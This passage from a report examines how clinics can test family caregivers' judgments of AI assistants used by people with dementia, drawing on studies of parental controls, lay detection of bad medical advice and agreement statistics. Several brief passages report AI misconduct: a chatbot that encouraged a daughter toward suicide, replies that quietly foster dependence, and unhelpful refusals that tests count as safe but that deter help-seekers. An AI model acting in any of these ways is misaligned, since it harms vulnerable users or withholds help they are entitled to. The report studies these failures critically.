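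Visibility also can't explain the whole gap. In 27 posts, parents described a young person using AI for emotional support or advice, so they knew about it. Only seven parental posts named emotional support as a benefit, so at least 20 of those 27 did not. Some parents were reacting to news of a teenager who had died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot, which would make them reluctant to call it helpful. Still, showing caregivers more of the conversation may not be enough to make them count comfort as help.

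All this is at most suggestive in the case of the mother in the kitchen. Her daughter would probably notice a missed pill or an alarming message sooner than an ordinary chat that made the evening less lonely. A clinic that asks the daughter only what she has noticed will therefore tend to hear about the failures.

### How many parents know about the use at all

Articles about children and AI often repeat that 64% of parents did not know their teenager had used generative AI. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the figure to *The dawn of the AI era*, a 2024 report by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's media.

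The figure is too old to quote as a current rate. A later Common Sense Media survey found that nearly three-quarters of US teenagers had used AI companions, so a parent who now assumes their teenager has tried AI will usually be right.

Berkane and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which most parents were unaware of how their children used generative AI, and a 2026 study in which parents thought of it mainly as a learning tool and overlooked other uses. In another 2026 study, only about a fifth of parents said they had talked with their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months. None of these studies directly updates the 64% figure, but together they suggest that many parents who know their children use AI still can't describe how they use it.

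Before asking the daughter for her verdict, a clinic can easily check how much she knows about the help by asking what she thinks her mother uses the assistant for and comparing her answer with the usage record. If she says "just the tablets" and the record is mostly evening conversation, her general impression covers only a small part of the help.

### What parents object to when they read an exchange

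Driscoll and colleagues studied how parents respond when they can read the conversation itself. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, write children's questions and a chatbot's replies. Four parents rated 66 of these exchanges, and the researchers kept 12 that seemed realistic and that the parents disagreed about. They then interviewed 24 other parents of children aged 6 to 18, who read as many of the 12 as they could in 45 minutes. The parents said what concerned them, how they would change the reply and what they would want to know about such a conversation.

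Many of the objections were to replies that looked safe. When a child asked how to open a door without a key, the chatbot refused on safety and legal grounds, and parents complained that it never asked why the child wanted to know. In a reply about a website blocked at school, it suggested waiting until the child got home, which some parents thought undermined the rule. One parent thought the word "asphyxiation", used in an answer about leaving the stove on, was too hard for a child.

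The most common concern, raised by 20 of the 24 parents, was the child's own question and what it might indicate about the child's intentions. Thirteen parents said that a reply missed what the child meant, and eight found a reply unsuited to the child's age, mostly because it was too complex. Seven worried about a reply's emotional effect, and five said a reply introduced unsafe ideas the child hadn't asked about.

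A caregiver who reads a transcript judges the recipient as well as the assistant. If a daughter reads that her mother asked about the same tablet nine times in one morning, she may be so alarmed about her mother's memory that she rates the assistant poorly, even though it answered correctly every time. A clinic can separate the two judgments by asking "Did anything your mother said worry you?" before "What did you think of the replies?"

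The parents' wishes about oversight don't match their objections very well. Twenty wanted alerts about worrying activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries, and some wanted more than one. An alert about a dangerous subject would not have shown them a word that was too difficult or a refusal that missed the point. Alerts can help a parent step in during an emergency, but they are a poor basis for judging ordinary help.

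These counts come from 24 parents reading exchanges that the researchers picked because parents disagreed about them, so they don't show how often real conversations would cause concern. Each exchange was also a single question and reply, which matters because parents tend to react to one alarming event, while specialists look for a pattern over time. The researchers did not ask any children what they thought of the replies or of being monitored.

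### What the products show caregivers at present

The main assistants show caregivers much less than many of these parents wanted. Parents who supervise a teenager's account with Meta can see up to ten broad topics that the teenager asked Meta AI about in the last seven days. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* explains that parents don't see the questions or replies, and that the teenager can see the same list. In Meta's example, a question about how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him appears as "Relationships". That heading also covers couples, self-identity and interactions with AI, so a parent can't tell from it whether the teenager asked about helping a friend or is having a romance with a chatbot.

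According to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), a topic appears on the parent's list even when the assistant did not answer the question. A parent who sees "Health and Wellbeing" therefore can't tell whether the teenager received any help. Meta launched the lists in April for Facebook, Messenger and Instagram, and extended them to its separate AI app in October (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

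Meta also alerts parents who supervise a teenager on Instagram if the teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI (Meta, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, 2026). The alerts began in July in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and are due to reach the rest of the world by the end of the year, according to Good Morning America's *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).

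OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* states that a parent who links their account to a teenager's can change settings and block use during certain hours but can't access conversations. The parent also gets no list of topics. OpenAI may notify the parent if trained reviewers find a serious self-harm concern or possible signs of disordered eating, or if it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The notice briefly describes the type of concern but includes no transcript. OpenAI says it keeps the violence alerts narrow so that they don't cover fiction, gaming or general anger. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

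OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users nominate a friend, relative or caregiver. The user chooses one person, who has to accept. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the company notifies the contact only if trained reviewers think a conversation about suicide shows a serious safety concern. OpenAI tells the user beforehand that it may notify the contact, and it gives the contact only the general reason.

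Other companies mostly let parents turn features on or off. Driscoll and colleagues describe controls that let parents block or allow AI features from Google, Apple and Microsoft, and set content and time limits on Amazon's Alexa+ Kids. Google tells parents to look for a child's saved activity in an app on the My Activity page on the child's own device.

None of these alerts would help the daughter judge the tablet reminders, because they cover only suicide, disordered eating and violence. She would not get an alert if the assistant told her mother to take a second blood-pressure tablet, so a month without one is no evidence that the advice was good. OpenAI also warns that its notifications may not identify every concern even within those subjects.

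The clinic also can't count on the daughter to get the conversations through a caregiver's account. With a product like ChatGPT, the clinic would normally have to ask the mother to open her own history, which at least gives her a chance to refuse.

### Asking the caregiver and the recipient separately

Even a daughter who has seen the whole conversation may not say what she thinks of it while her mother is listening. Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, saw this happen while testing a voice agent that asks about symptoms before a specialist appointment. Thirty adults with suspected dementia took part, and 18 of them had an informant, usually a spouse or adult child, who sat beside them and could also answer.

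Some informants agreed with the patient's account even when they seemed to think it was wrong, or withheld a correction to avoid conflict. These informants often gave the specialist conflicting information later. A few told the research team that they hadn't wanted to upset their relative in an interview that would not affect care, but felt they had to speak up when the specialist needed the facts. Patients took nearly three turns for every one the informant took in the agent interviews, compared with about one and a half in the specialists' interviews.

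The researchers compared 25 pairs of interviews and used both transcripts in each pair to decide which symptoms the patient had. The agent's interviews brought out 83.5% of those symptoms. Breithaupt and colleagues suspect that some were missed because informants stayed silent, but they couldn't measure how many. Patients and informants may also have remembered more by the second interview.

This is weaker evidence for separate interviews than it first appears, because the study had none. Breithaupt and colleagues note that specialists, too, can rarely see the patient and informant separately, so many informants probably spoke up in front of the patient once they thought it mattered. The agent was also instructed to address the patient directly, which would have reduced the informants' share of the turns. The researchers still plan to interview the two separately in a telephone version, which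 seems right because informants shouldn't have to choose between hurting the patient and misinforming the clinic.

The clinic should therefore speak to the daughter where her mother can't hear and tell her that her answers will affect whether the assistant stays or changes. If she thinks the form is a formality, she may spare everyone's feelings even when she is alone.

The mother needs the same privacy. If her daughter chose the assistant, the mother may be reluctant to call it a nuisance in front of her. The interviewer shouldn't repeat either person's answers to the other without permission, because that will make the next interview less frank.

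### How much of the transcript to read

Of the four bases, only the transcript contains the advice word for word. It also includes the ordinary conversations that caregivers tend to miss. Caregivers need the transcript to answer questions such as "Did the assistant explain this in words she could follow?"

The recipient may have told the assistant things because no relative was listening. One teenager in the Reddit study told ChatGPT things they did not tell their parents or friends. Others worried that AI used as a therapist offers no confidentiality. An adult with dementia has at least as strong a claim to privacy as a teenager, and her transcript may well include complaints about a relative who wants to read it.

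Letting a caregiver read the whole log could also spoil the review. A recipient who knows that a relative reads it may stop confiding in the AI, and would lose a benefit that the review was meant to assess. Or they may delete the sensitive parts, as one parent on Reddit knew their child was doing. The remaining log would look complete but contain mostly harmless exchanges. How often this happens is unknown, since neither Berkane and colleagues nor Driscoll and colleagues measured it.

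Many of the parents whom Driscoll and colleagues interviewed recognised the trade-off between safety and privacy, and some said outright that safety should come first. Others would reduce their monitoring as children grew older, so that a teenager could ask about something sensitive without expecting a parent to read it. The researchers propose privacy by default. An alert would prompt a short conversation between parent and child, and the parent would see more only for a stated purpose and a limited time. The child would know about any change in access, which would return to the minimum once the concern had passed.

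Berkane and colleagues likewise prefer conversation to closer monitoring, because a parent will usually learn about emotional support only if the child chooses to describe it. Meta similarly suggests that parents look at the topic list with their teenager and ask the teenager to show how they use AI. This protects privacy well, but teenagers who pick the examples will probably leave out the embarrassing ones, so a reviewer shouldn't treat what they show as typical.

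A clinic could adapt these ideas to the kitchen assistant as follows. No one has tested this procedure.

1. Ask the daughter for her general impression and for what she has seen before showing her any of the log, since reading it may change both answers.
2. Tell the mother which parts of the log the clinic wants to read, who will read them and when the reading will stop. Ask again on the day, because she may have forgotten.
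3. Have the pharmacist read every exchange about medicines. Show the daughter only those where she may know something the pharmacist doesn't, such as a recent change of dose.
4. Have a member of staff draw a random sample of the other exchanges, and let the mother decide which of them her daughter may see.
5. Show the daughter more only if something specific goes wrong, such as a double dose. Tell the mother, set an end date and keep to it.

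The sample should be random because a selection of worrying exchanges would repeat the parents' problem on Reddit, where conspicuous conversations crowded out ordinary ones. A random sample will show what everyday help is like, but it is a bad way to find rare mistakes. If five in every 100 exchanges went wrong, a random ten would include none of them about 60% of the time. The clinic would need to read about 60 exchanges to reduce that chance to 5%. The pharmacist therefore reads every exchange about medicines, where one mistake could do serious harm.

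If the mother can't understand the request even in simple words, a member of staff should read the conversation instead of her daughter, within whatever rules on consent apply. The daughter can still answer specific questions that come out of it, such as whether the doctor changed her mother's dose last week, without learning what her mother said about her husband.

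## Testing caregivers' verdicts on AI advice against experts'

Suppose the mother lets her daughter read the exchange about the blood-pressure tablet. The assistant told the mother not to take another, and the daughter thinks that was good advice. If it had told her to go ahead, just as calmly and clearly, the daughter might have approved of that too. Her approval is only evidence that the advice was right if she would have objected to wrong advice.

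Few researchers have had caregivers and experts judge the same AI answers. In the closest comparison, the two groups mostly preferred the same models, but the caregivers may have chosen them because the answers were clear and practical. Other studies suggest that lay readers often accept poor medical advice when it is well written.

### Caregivers and specialists ranking the same answers

In the hypospadias study, Kang and colleagues asked 23 specialists and the 36 caregivers to rank five models' answers to ten questions about the surgery. For each question, raters ranked the five answers on several criteria without knowing which model wrote which. The best answer scored five and the worst scored one. In the safety audit, the eight clinicians flagged anything unsafe in the 50 answers as mild, moderate or severe.

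The table shows the rankings alongside the safety audit results. A flag is one clinician's objection to one answer. The weighted score counts a severe flag as three points, a moderate flag as two and a mild flag as one.

| Model | Caregivers' median rank score | Specialists' median rank score | Severe flags | All flags | Weighted safety score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
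| DeepSeek | 4 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 3 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 33 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| OpenEvidence | 2 | 2 | 5 | 39 | 58 |

The caregivers' and specialists' rankings correlated at 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only five models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 1.00. Readers can reproduce the correlation from the medians in the table. If the caregivers had given OpenEvidence a 4 instead of a 2, the correlation would have dropped to about 0.29.

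Both caregivers and specialists scored how easy the answers were to understand and act on, but only the specialists scored medical quality, relevance, applicability and the reliability of sources. The researchers did not ask the caregivers whether the answers were safe, and they removed the references from the caregivers' copies.

Even so, the caregivers' ranking matches the safety audit fairly well. They ranked the model with the fewest flags first and the one with the most flags last, which could mean that parents sense danger in an answer even when nobody asks them about it.

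A simpler explanation is that OpenEvidence, a specialised medical model, was hard to read. Specialists gave it a median of 1 for comprehensibility, the lowest possible score, and caregivers gave it 2. Caregivers most often cited detail and comprehensibility when explaining their rankings, so they may have marked OpenEvidence down for its academic prose rather than its unsafe advice. Among the mid-ranked models, which differed less in readability, caregivers' rankings did not match the safety scores. Caregivers preferred Zhipu Qingyan to ChatGPT-4o, although its weighted safety score was more than twice as high.

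A parent could be expected to notice some of the severe errors but not others. When asked about a child who had trouble urinating after surgery, OpenEvidence gave an academic list of possible causes and did not treat the problem as a possible emergency. A worried parent might well object to that answer because it doesn't say what to do. ChatGPT-4o advised leaving a catheter in for about 24 weeks, although the European guideline mentions a few weeks at most. Zhipu Qingyan recommended routine X-ray studies of the urethra three and six months after surgery, which are invasive and expose the child to radiation. Both instructions are easy to understand and follow, so a parent would need to know normal surgical practice to see anything wrong with them.

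On the three questions with the highest stakes, caregivers' median rating for OpenEvidence fell to 1, and two of OpenEvidence's three severe errors were in those answers. This is the study's best sign that caregivers noticed something wrong. But they also gave ChatGPT-4o only a 2 on those questions, though none of its answers to them were flagged for severe errors.

A ranking also can't show whether advice is acceptable, which is what the clinic wants to know about the one assistant the daughter has to judge. If all five answers were dangerous, one would still come first and score five.

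Showing caregivers the references might not have helped them, because a parent who checked every one would have been drawn towards OpenEvidence, the least safe of the five models. All 47 of its references were genuine, but it had the most severe flags. DeepSeek invented a third of its references and had no severe flags.

The experts weren't uniformly reliable either. The nine severe flags fell on only five answers. Four of those answers each drew a severe flag from two of the eight clinicians, and the fifth drew one from a single clinician. Kang and colleagues call this strong convergence, but at least six of the eight clinicians rated each of those answers as less serious or as safe. Ratings also varied with experience. Senior specialists gave Gemini a median of 5 and OpenEvidence a median of 1, while junior ones gave them 4 and 2. A clinic that replaces the daughter's opinion with one junior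 doctor's may gain less than it expects.

The researchers collected the answers from free websites on 6 April 2025, so the ranking of the models doesn't help anyone choosing an assistant now. Other researchers can still reuse the design, which measures caregivers' preferences, experts' preferences and safety separately.

### What caregivers mean by accuracy

Reviews often ask caregivers to rate an answer's accuracy, and caregivers say they care about it. Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, surveyed 191 US caregivers about GPT-4o's answers to questions about common childhood infections. Before reading the answers, more than 80% of the caregivers placed accuracy and credibility in the top two levels of importance. Each caregiver then rated six answers on eight qualities and on overall satisfaction, which produced 1,146 ratings.

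The researchers calculated how strongly each quality predicted satisfaction when the other seven stayed the same. An odds ratio of 2 means that one extra point out of five for that quality doubled the odds of a higher satisfaction rating.

| Quality | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 | 1.95 to 3.27 |
| Thoroughness | 2.15 | 1.69 to 2.73 |
| Accuracy | 1.81 | 1.38 to 2.36 |
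| Readability and style | 1.75 | 1.43 to 2.13 |
| Credibility | 1.52 | 1.19 to 1.94 |
| Empathy and warmth | 1.48 | 1.27 to 1.72 |
| Clarity | 1.45 | 1.14 to 1.86 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.05 | 0.82 to 1.33 |

Usefulness came first, but its interval overlaps with accuracy's, so the order of the top few is uncertain. The definition of accuracy matters more for a reviewer. It was the "perceived correctness of the response", and Huang and colleagues had already dropped any quality that takes medical expertise to judge, such as whether an answer follows clinical guidelines or could do harm. That was sensible for a study of satisfaction, but it means that a parent who gave a 5 for accuracy thought the answer seemed right. The researchers did not compare those scores with clinicians' scores for the same answers.

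Caregivers agreed with one another more about accuracy than about any other quality. This doesn't establish that their judgments were reliable, because people who rely on the same surface features will agree whether or not those features indicate accuracy. Most of the answers also scored well on every quality, which left less room for disagreement.

The caregivers' comments show that they relied partly on tone, length, sources and disclaimers, none of which would help a parent notice a wrong dose. One doubted the information because the tone was too familiar for a medical professional, and another found an answer too short to be credible. Several wanted a recognised source and named WebMD, a commercial health website that the researchers note isn't always accurate. Disclaimers raised trust in answers about treatment or serious symptoms but lowered it in answers to simple questions.

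Caregivers did notice when practical information was missing. Of 415 negative comments, 77 were complaints that an answer lacked a useful next step or a sense of urgency, and one caregiver worried that vague advice could delay a trip to the emergency room. The clinicians in the hypospadias audit objected to OpenEvidence's answer about urination for much the same reasons. So a caregiver can reliably report that an answer left out when to call a doctor, but a clinician has to judge whether a threshold it included was right.

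### Whether lay readers notice bad advice

In a University of Kansas study, *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT*, Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues (2024) asked 116 parents to rate health texts written by an expert or by ChatGPT. The parents didn't know who had written each text, according to the university's account of the study (Lynch, 2024, *ChatGPT needs expert supervision to help parents with children’s health care information*). They mostly rated the two alike, and where they did differ, they found ChatGPT's text more trustworthy and more accurate. The study is sometimes taken as evidence that parents can't tell good advice from bad.

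But an expert had supervised ChatGPT's text to deal with errors, and Lynch reports that some early AI drafts contained incorrect information. The parents may have been right to trust the finished text. The project began soon after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and its results are now mostly of historical interest.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them too. Four doctors judged whether each AI answer was accurate. The researchers then chose 30 accurate AI answers, 30 less accurate ones and 30 written by doctors. In the experiment that most directly tested whether people detect bad advice, 96 people each read ten of the 90 answers, without knowing the source, and said whether each was valid.

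| Source of the answer | Readers who called it valid | Readers who called it invalid |
|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 5% |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 13% |
| Doctor | 81% | 19% |

Readers rejected only 13% of the less accurate AI answers, compared with 5% of the accurate ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. They were about as willing to follow the less accurate AI advice as the doctors' advice. They also found the less accurate AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, which often seemed hastily written.

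The 13% is probably an underestimate of what people can detect. An answer could count as low accuracy even if one doctor called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some of those answers were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. The readers were members of the public, mostly aged 18 to 49, who imagined themselves as the patient. A mother who has managed her son's asthma for six years would presumably do better on questions about asthma.

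Whether people recognise bad advice also depends on the kind of error. In *But it sounded confident*, people largely agreed that accurate chatbot advice was right. Depending on the scenario, they were either strongly sceptical of inaccurate advice or notably inclined to agree with it. The researchers suggest automation bias, a tendency to trust information because it comes from a machine. Automation bias can't fully explain such agreement, since readers in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues accepted poor answers without being told that a machine had written them.

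Today's models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 did, but that may not make the caregiver's job easier, because a daughter who has read 50 good answers in a row has little reason to check the next one closely. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings carry over because newer models can still invent things. A better reason is that readers know no more medicine than they did before. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* shows that errors still occur. Five chatbots answered 20 questions about hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection, often coherently but with occasional mistakes about vaccines and infection control that could affect safety.

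Medical training does seem to help. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, gave three doctors 70 real questions about medicines, each with one answer from ChatGPT 3.5 and one from a hospital's drug information centre. The doctors had one, four and 23 years of experience and didn't know which answer was which. All three found factual errors more often in ChatGPT's answers. This result isn't evidence about current models, and the doctors had an advantage because they saw both answers side by side. But it suggests that a reader with fairly modest clinical experience can see differences that lay readers mostly miss.

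Experts have biases too. When three doctors in the project by Shekar and colleagues knew which answers came from AI, they rated those answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers. Six other doctors who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Because the two groups were different people, the label may not explain the whole difference in ratings. Still, a clinic could mix a few pharmacist-written answers in with the AI answers and hide the source of each.

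None of these experiments tested family caregivers on advice that experts had judged to be wrong. The gap is even wider for dementia. *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks of AI answers to these caregivers as underexplored. A daughter with no medical training would probably also miss many errors about medicines, though this is an inference.

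### Alarming moments and patterns over time

Some harm is visible only over several weeks of conversations. If the mother starts talking to the assistant every evening and stops ringing her friends, each conversation may still be kind and sensible.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, compared how eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology judged young people's chats with AI companions. Eleven people aged 13 to 21 had donated the chats from Character.ai, a companion platform. Each parent or expert read roughly four excerpts while thinking aloud, then discussed what was risky and what should happen next.

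Parents tended to call a conversation high risk as soon as one worrying thing appeared, such as flirtation or a mention of suicide, so they wanted to hear about many subjects, including sex, drugs and bullying. Experts wanted to know whether the worrying thing kept coming up, whether it was getting worse and how much time the young person was spending on it. Most experts would involve parents only in a crisis, because they thought teenagers who feel watched stop confiding.

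The two groups' views overlapped more than this contrast suggests. One expert said any mention of suicide should be reported, just as it would be in a counselling session. Another would suggest a hotline after a passing mention and tell the parents if the mentions became a pattern.

The study also does not show that the experts were right and the parents wrong, because Yu and colleagues did not follow what happened to the young people and so could not test either group's judgement against an outcome. Four of the 13 experts completed only part of the study. All the participants had links to the full conversations, but the excerpts themselves gave them little chance to see a pattern. Reacting to a single mention of suicide is reasonable, because a false alarm leads to an awkward conversation and a missed warning may lead to a death. A reviewer can learn very little about dependence on the assistant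 from a single evening.

Some disagreements were about values rather than risk. Parents objected when a character treated casual sex or infidelity as normal, because they were trying to teach their children otherwise, while experts asked whether the young person was practising something useful, such as setting boundaries. Yu and colleagues give the example of an AI that affirms a teenager's same-gender attraction, which an expert may find supportive and a conservative parent may find harmful. When a caregiver marks an answer as bad, the clinic should therefore ask whether it was mistaken, which a pharmacist can settle, or whether it went against the family's values, which a pharmacist can't.

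Specialists can also recognise advice that looks safe but isn't. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) showed invented conversations to 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with young people in difficulty. These practitioners picked out replies that seemed appropriate but could leave a young person worse off. One example the researchers discuss is refusal, which many automated tests count as the safe response but which can put off someone already reluctant to ask for help.

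Parents do notice this, and some in the study by Driscoll and colleagues complained about an unhelpful refusal. Caregivers can also recognise blatant harm once they see it. Berkane and colleagues describe a parent who found encouragement toward suicide in their daughter's chat history. Caregivers have the most difficulty judging advice that is neither blatantly harmful nor annoying, such as friendly replies that gradually encourage someone to rely on the assistant.

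If the daughter is alarmed to read that her mother told the kitchen assistant "I've nobody else to talk to", that is a good reason to look further. The clinic can ask the mother's permission to check how often she has said something similar and whether her evenings with the assistant are getting longer. Saying it once, on the anniversary of her husband's death, means something different from saying it on 20 nights out of 30.

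### What the caregiver can score alone

A clinic could copy the design of *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), in which five physicians and ten lay people read the same AI answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians scored the answers for accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, while the lay readers scored how easy they were to understand and act on, and how much they trusted them. A reviewer can compare the two sets of scores to check whether trust falls as potential harm rises. If a caregiver trusts the answers that worry a pharmacist as much as the others, that trust shouldn't count as evidence of accuracy.

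The earlier sorting of questions left correctness for an expert to judge. The table below sorts the parts of a single answer in the same way, and is inferred from the studies above.

| Part of the answer | What the caregiver can score alone | What needs a qualified check |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Whether she found it clear and polite | Nothing |
| Household facts | Whether it fits who is at home, where the tablets are and whom to ring | Nothing, unless the fact affects treatment |
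| Next step | Whether it said what to do and when to get help | Whether that step is right and soon enough |
| Prescription | Whether a doctor has changed something recently | Whether the advice matches the current prescription |
| Doses, side effects and interactions | Nothing | All of it, by a pharmacist or doctor |
| Missing warnings | Whether she was left with an obvious question | Whether anything important is absent |
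| References | Nothing, beyond whether she wanted some | Whether they exist and support the advice |
| Immediate danger | Any mention of suicide, abuse or an overdose, which she should report at once | What to do about it |
| Growing dependence | Changes she has seen at home | Whether the conversations show a pattern over time |

If the daughter doesn't object to a dose, the clinic should leave the pharmacist's box empty until the pharmacist has read the answer. Asking her "Did anything here surprise you?" is also better than asking "Was this accurate?", because it may bring out something only she knows instead of inviting her to guess about pharmacology. If a form already has an accuracy score, the clinic can relabel it "seemed accurate to the caregiver".

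### Measuring a caregiver's detection rate

The clinic can test the daughter by hiding answers it knows to be wrong among correct ones and counting how many she catches, rather than assuming she would do as badly as the readers of GPT-3's answers. No study covered here has tried this with caregivers who review AI advice, so the procedure and numbers below are only an illustration.

A pharmacist collects 40 short answers like those the assistant gives, confirms that they are correct, and then changes one fact in each of ten answers. Some changes should concern medicines, such as a doubled dose or a missing warning, and others the household, such as an old phone number for the daughter. The altered answers need the same length and tone as the rest, or the daughter may catch them by their style. A second pharmacist should read all 40 without knowing which ones are altered, because the hypospadias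 clinicians seldom agreed on what was severe. If the two pharmacists disagree about an answer, they replace it.

The clinic should test the daughter on paper, away from the mother and her assistant. It should tell her beforehand that some answers are wrong, go through the corrections with her straight afterwards and keep the sheets, so that she doesn't go home remembering a false dose. The warning will make her more suspicious than usual, so her score will probably overstate how well she judges answers day to day.

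Suppose she marks the answers like this:

| Type of answer | Number shown | Number she marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the household | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong about medicines | 6 | 2 |
| Correct | 30 | 3 |

Her detection rate, the share of wrong answers she caught, is six out of ten, or 60%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers she marked as wrong, is three out of 30, or 10%. The clinic needs both figures because someone who marks every answer as wrong will have a detection rate of 100%.

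Suppose she reads 200 real answers the following month, ten of which are wrong, with the same mix of errors. At these rates she would catch six of the ten and also object to 19 of the 190 correct answers. She would approve the other 175, and four of those would be wrong. An answer she has approved therefore has a 2.3% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% before she read it.

In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, the rates were 13% for the less accurate answers and 5% for the accurate ones. At those rates, her approval would reduce the chance of error only from 5% to 4.6%, so the clinic would learn almost nothing from it.

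Ten altered answers are enough to identify a caregiver who catches nearly everything or nearly nothing, but not to measure a detection rate precisely. A caregiver who catches six of the ten could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so the clinic shouldn't treat a daughter who catches six as a better judge than a son who catches four. The clinic can get a firmer figure by repeating the test with new errors, and it can combine many caregivers' results to see which kinds of error they usually miss.

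She should also be allowed to answer "I can't tell". The clinic can count that as a catch if it actually sends such answers to the pharmacist. If nobody follows them up, the error gets through and the answer counts as a miss.

In this example, the 60% averages two very different results. The daughter caught all four household errors but only two of the six medicine errors, so the pharmacist still has to read every answer about medicines. The pharmacist would probably have missed the old phone number, and a mother who followed that advice would have called a line nobody answers.

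## Measuring agreement and correcting caregivers' answers

To check caregivers' answers about recipients' feelings, a clinic can find pairs in which the recipient can still answer, ask both people the same question and see how often their answers match. It needs this comparison because, unlike with questions about tablets, it doesn't know which answers are wrong and so can't hide wrong ones in a test. The mismatches show how far to trust caregivers' answers in general. With some further assumptions, the clinic can also use them to adjust what caregivers report about people who can no longer answer.

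### Running the check

Suppose the clinic looks after 200 households that use the kitchen assistant. In 100, both the recipient and the caregiver can answer, and in the other 100 only the caregiver can. The clinic wants to know how many recipients would like more company in the evenings, because many of them talk to the assistant at night.

The clinic should put the question to all 100 dyads, since those who volunteer may get on unusually well. An interviewer should see the two people separately, ask both about the same period and give both the same answer choices. Hussain and colleagues recommend interviewing both on the same day, because dementia symptoms change unpredictably, and in person, because postal forms accounted for many of the unanswered questions in their data. The clinic must later ask caregivers in the other 100 households exactly the same caregiver question, or it will have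 checked a different question from the one it relies on.

The clinic should also decide beforehand how large a gap it can accept. *Application of Mixed Effects Limits of Agreement*, a comparison of devices that measure breathing rate, recommends setting the range in advance to avoid bias. Otherwise, a clinic that has already bought 200 assistants might accept whatever gap it found. Römhild and colleagues allowed a gap of three points on the QoL-AD, which was about half a standard deviation.

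### Reading the mean gap, the limits and the ICC together

The invented scores below show why one statistic isn't enough. In each row, six mothers rate the assistant from 0 to 10 and their daughters predict those ratings, listed in the same order. Real checks need far more than six mother-daughter pairs.

| Pattern | Mothers | Daughters | Mean gap | Limits of agreement | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
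| Every daughter is three points out, in either direction | 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 | 6, 5, 10, 8, 1, 6 | 0 | −6.6 to +6.6 | 0.31 |
| Every daughter is two points too low | 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 | 7, 6, 5, 3, 2, 1 | −2 | −2 to −2 | 0.74 |
| The mothers all feel much the same | 7, 8, 7, 8, 7, 8 | 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 0 | −1.3 to +1.3 | 0.38 |

When every daughter is three points out, mothers and daughters still both average 6, because three daughters guess too high and three too low.

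The limits of agreement show errors that the averages hide. To calculate them, the clinic subtracts each mother's score from her daughter's, then finds the mean and standard deviation of the differences. The limits lie two standard deviations above and below the mean, and about 95% of future differences should fall between them. Here the standard deviation is 3.3, so the limits are 6.6 points above and below the mean. If another daughter from this group predicted a 5, her mother's rating could be almost anything.

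The daughters whose predictions are always two points too low are much more useful, because the clinic can correct them by adding two points. Their ICC is 0.74 because the version used here counts a constant gap as disagreement. A version that ignores constant gaps would give 1.

When the mothers all feel much the same about the assistant, the ICC is only 0.38, even though every daughter's answer is within a point of her mother's. The ICC is low because it compares the disagreement within dyads with the differences between them, and these mothers hardly differ. The daughters' answers are accurate enough for most purposes, but they would not help the clinic work out which mother likes the assistant least.

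The care-home staff in the data Römhild and colleagues analysed had a small mean gap but wide limits. Family caregivers' limits ran from 16.2 points below the person's own rating to 6.7 above it. Both groups' limits fell well outside the three-point allowance.

Researchers sometimes misread the limits of agreement. Römhild and colleagues criticise the study by Bosboom and colleagues for calling agreement acceptable on the grounds that no more than 5% of patient-caregiver pairs fell outside the limits. About 5% will fall outside however bad the agreement is, because the limits are calculated to include about 95% of pairs. Agreement should be judged by how far apart the limits are. When caregivers in that study answered as they thought the patient would, the limits were 9.5 points in one direction and 15 in the other.

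Römhild and colleagues also say that correlation coefficients, including the ICC, should never be used to assess agreement. They are right about ordinary correlation, which would be perfect for the daughters whose ratings are always two points low. But an ICC that penalises constant gaps is acceptable if it is reported with the limits of agreement.

A report should state whether its intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is for a single rater or for the average of several. In *Item distribution and inter-rater reliability of the German version*, two proxies independently rated each of 73 nursing-home residents on the QoL-AD, a quality-of-life scale for people with dementia. The ICC was 0.65 for a single proxy's rating and 0.79 for the average of the two, which is higher because averaging cancels some of each proxy's error. A clinic that gets ratings from only one relative per household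 should use the single-rater figure, but a manufacturer could accurately quote the higher one.

### A care-home trial with four questionnaires

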